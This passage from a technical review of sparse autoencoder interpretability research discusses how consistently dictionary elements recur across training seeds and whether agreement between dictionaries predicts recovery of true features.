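3. They inserted each reduced reconstruction into GPT-2 and measured the change in next-token loss.
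4. They repeated the random choice ten times for each N.

Removing the unstable elements barely lowered explained variance and raised the loss only modestly. Removing far fewer stable elements did much more damage. The comparison favored a larger effect from the unstable elements, since four of them together fire on more tokens than one stable element (0.72% against 0.44%).

Elements that hardly affect the error probably differ between dictionaries because training constrains them less. But with massive activations, the elements ranked most important recurred least.

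#### A shared space with different elements

Unstable elements might be noise, or they might be different descriptions of the same part of the activation. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. They took the main directions spanned by one run's unstable elements and measured how well these accounted for another run's unstable elements. These directions accounted for them nearly as well as the second run's own main directions did.

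The unstable elements also occupied fewer dimensions. Their effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions they use, was 59–65% of the layer's 768, compared with 80–81% for stable elements. Part of this gap may arise because there are fewer unstable elements to fill the space. Their space is still large, at about 450 to 500 dimensions, so finding it again in another dictionary is a much weaker form of agreement than finding the same elements.

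An experiment with known features shows that the proposed mechanism can cause instability. The researchers created 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Elements for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs tended to find a similar space for them. Because these 20 features lay in a plane, many sets of elements could describe them about equally well. This does not prove that every unstable element in GPT-2 has the same cause.

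#### What changes stability

The results for different types of SAE support Paulo and Belrose's ranking. At similar L0, L1-penalised SAEs were much more stable than TopK SAEs but explained less variance. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity, was in between.

| Type of SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
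| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

As training lengthened from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of TopK elements fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

Combining runs helped more. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the elements of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 elements most likely to recur. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable elements. During that training, though, some elements moved towards directions that recur less often, so unstable directions can help reconstruction even if each contributes little.

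Measuring agreement also revealed a problem that label scores did not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable elements disappeared, but labels could still score highly. The frozen random decoders of Korznikov and colleagues would fail this check too, because each seed gives them different directions.

### Does agreement predict recovery?

Choi and colleagues tested whether dictionaries that agree with each other also match the true features. They created artificial activations in 768 dimensions by adding about 60 features per input. Their 16 settings differed in the total number of features, which ranged from 3,072 to 12,288, and in whether all features were equally common or a few were much more common than the rest. In each setting, they trained six types of SAE and their own method three times.

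Agreement between seeds correlated with recovery of the ground truth, at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for coefficients. Both agreement and recovery declined as the number of features grew and their frequencies became more uneven. The table shows the average similarity to the true features when all were equally common.

| True features | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
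| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The lowest TopK score is barely above chance, since the best of 12,288 random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.14. The range from near-perfect recovery to near-total failure also helps explain the high correlations, because dictionaries trained from different seeds must agree if they both recover the truth and will disagree if they learn almost nothing. The correlations combine easy and hard settings, so they do not show how well agreement would rank two fairly good dictionaries for the same data.

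Choi and colleagues' own method, which searches for the best coefficients for each input, recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings. On real activations from four models, its average agreement was 0.84 for directions and 0.78 for coefficients. They suggest that agreement was lower because real activations contain more concepts, have more uneven frequencies or are not exactly sums of directions.

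Song and colleagues also found that agreement between dictionaries and recovery of the true features rose together during training on artificial data. In their smallest test, with 16 features in eight dimensions, the features learned by TopK SAEs had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for L1-penalised SAEs. The second figure is close to chance, because in so few dimensions the best one-to-one matching of two random dictionaries would average about 0.5 to 0.6, depending on whether opposite directions count as similar.

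### When every run makes the same mistake

In Choi and colleagues' test, the true features were chosen independently of one another, with no hierarchy and no tendency to occur together. The test therefore leaves out the conditions most likely to make every seed learn the same wrong dictionary.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's two-feature example shows how separately trained dictionaries can agree perfectly and still miss a true feature. The true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but when each input can use only one element, the best dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). Every successful run learns these two elements, so the agreement between runs is 1, while the average similarity to the true features is only (1 + 0.71)/2 = 0.85.

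In this example, agreement is higher than recovery, so it is not the practical lower bound on recovery that Song and colleagues describe. Absorption can cause the same problem because L1 and TopK training both favour it whatever the seed, so more runs would repeat the mistake.

A stricter test also changes the data or the size of the dictionary. Peng and colleagues did this with two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the elements in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 elements had matches in all five larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their elements. A comparison using principal components usually gave 0% and never more than 15%.

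These results seem to conflict with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries agree less, but Peng and colleagues' theory could explain both. It predicts that a small dictionary contains the most common features and that larger ones keep these and add rarer ones. The common elements would then recur at every size, while a large dictionary would also contain many rare elements that vary between runs.

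If dictionaries trained on different texts contain matching elements, those elements are less likely to be accidents of one dataset. They could still reflect errors that the training method makes on every dataset. For example, in both dictionaries, the "starts with S" element could fail to activate on "short" because the element for "short" has absorbed that feature. This could happen with any English text, since "short" always starts with S.

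Agreement also does not show that the network uses an element. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes elements that matched known features with a similarity of almost 1 but had no causal effect. Up to 77% of the recovered features in a poor SAE had no causal effect, compared with 9% in an excellent one.

### When good dictionaries disagree

Low agreement is not proof of failure. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 elements on data with 80 true features. The average similarity to the true features was 0.95, but two runs had an average similarity of only 0.77 to each other. They attribute the lower similarity between runs to spare elements, since several elements can match the same feature about equally well and different runs can learn different ones. The measure also adds to the gap, because the comparison with the true features uses only the 80 best-matching elements,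 while the comparison between runs includes all 160.

The clock example is a clearer case because neither dictionary has spare elements or errors. Each set of four elements describes the time completely, and the data give no reason to prefer either set. The elements have a similarity of 0.71 across the two dictionaries, but the planes they span are identical. A researcher can therefore trust the plane rather than the individual elements, as with the dense elements in Gemma 2 2B.

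Still, disagreement alone cannot show that two dictionaries are both valid. *PhysSAE* (2026) applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations. It reports an average similarity of about 0.35 between matched elements from different seeds, and interprets the dictionaries as different but equally valid descriptions. However, two poorly trained dictionaries could be just as dissimilar. To support the paper's interpretation, researchers would need to show that the dictionaries span the same space, reconstruct activations equally well and have similar effects on the network.
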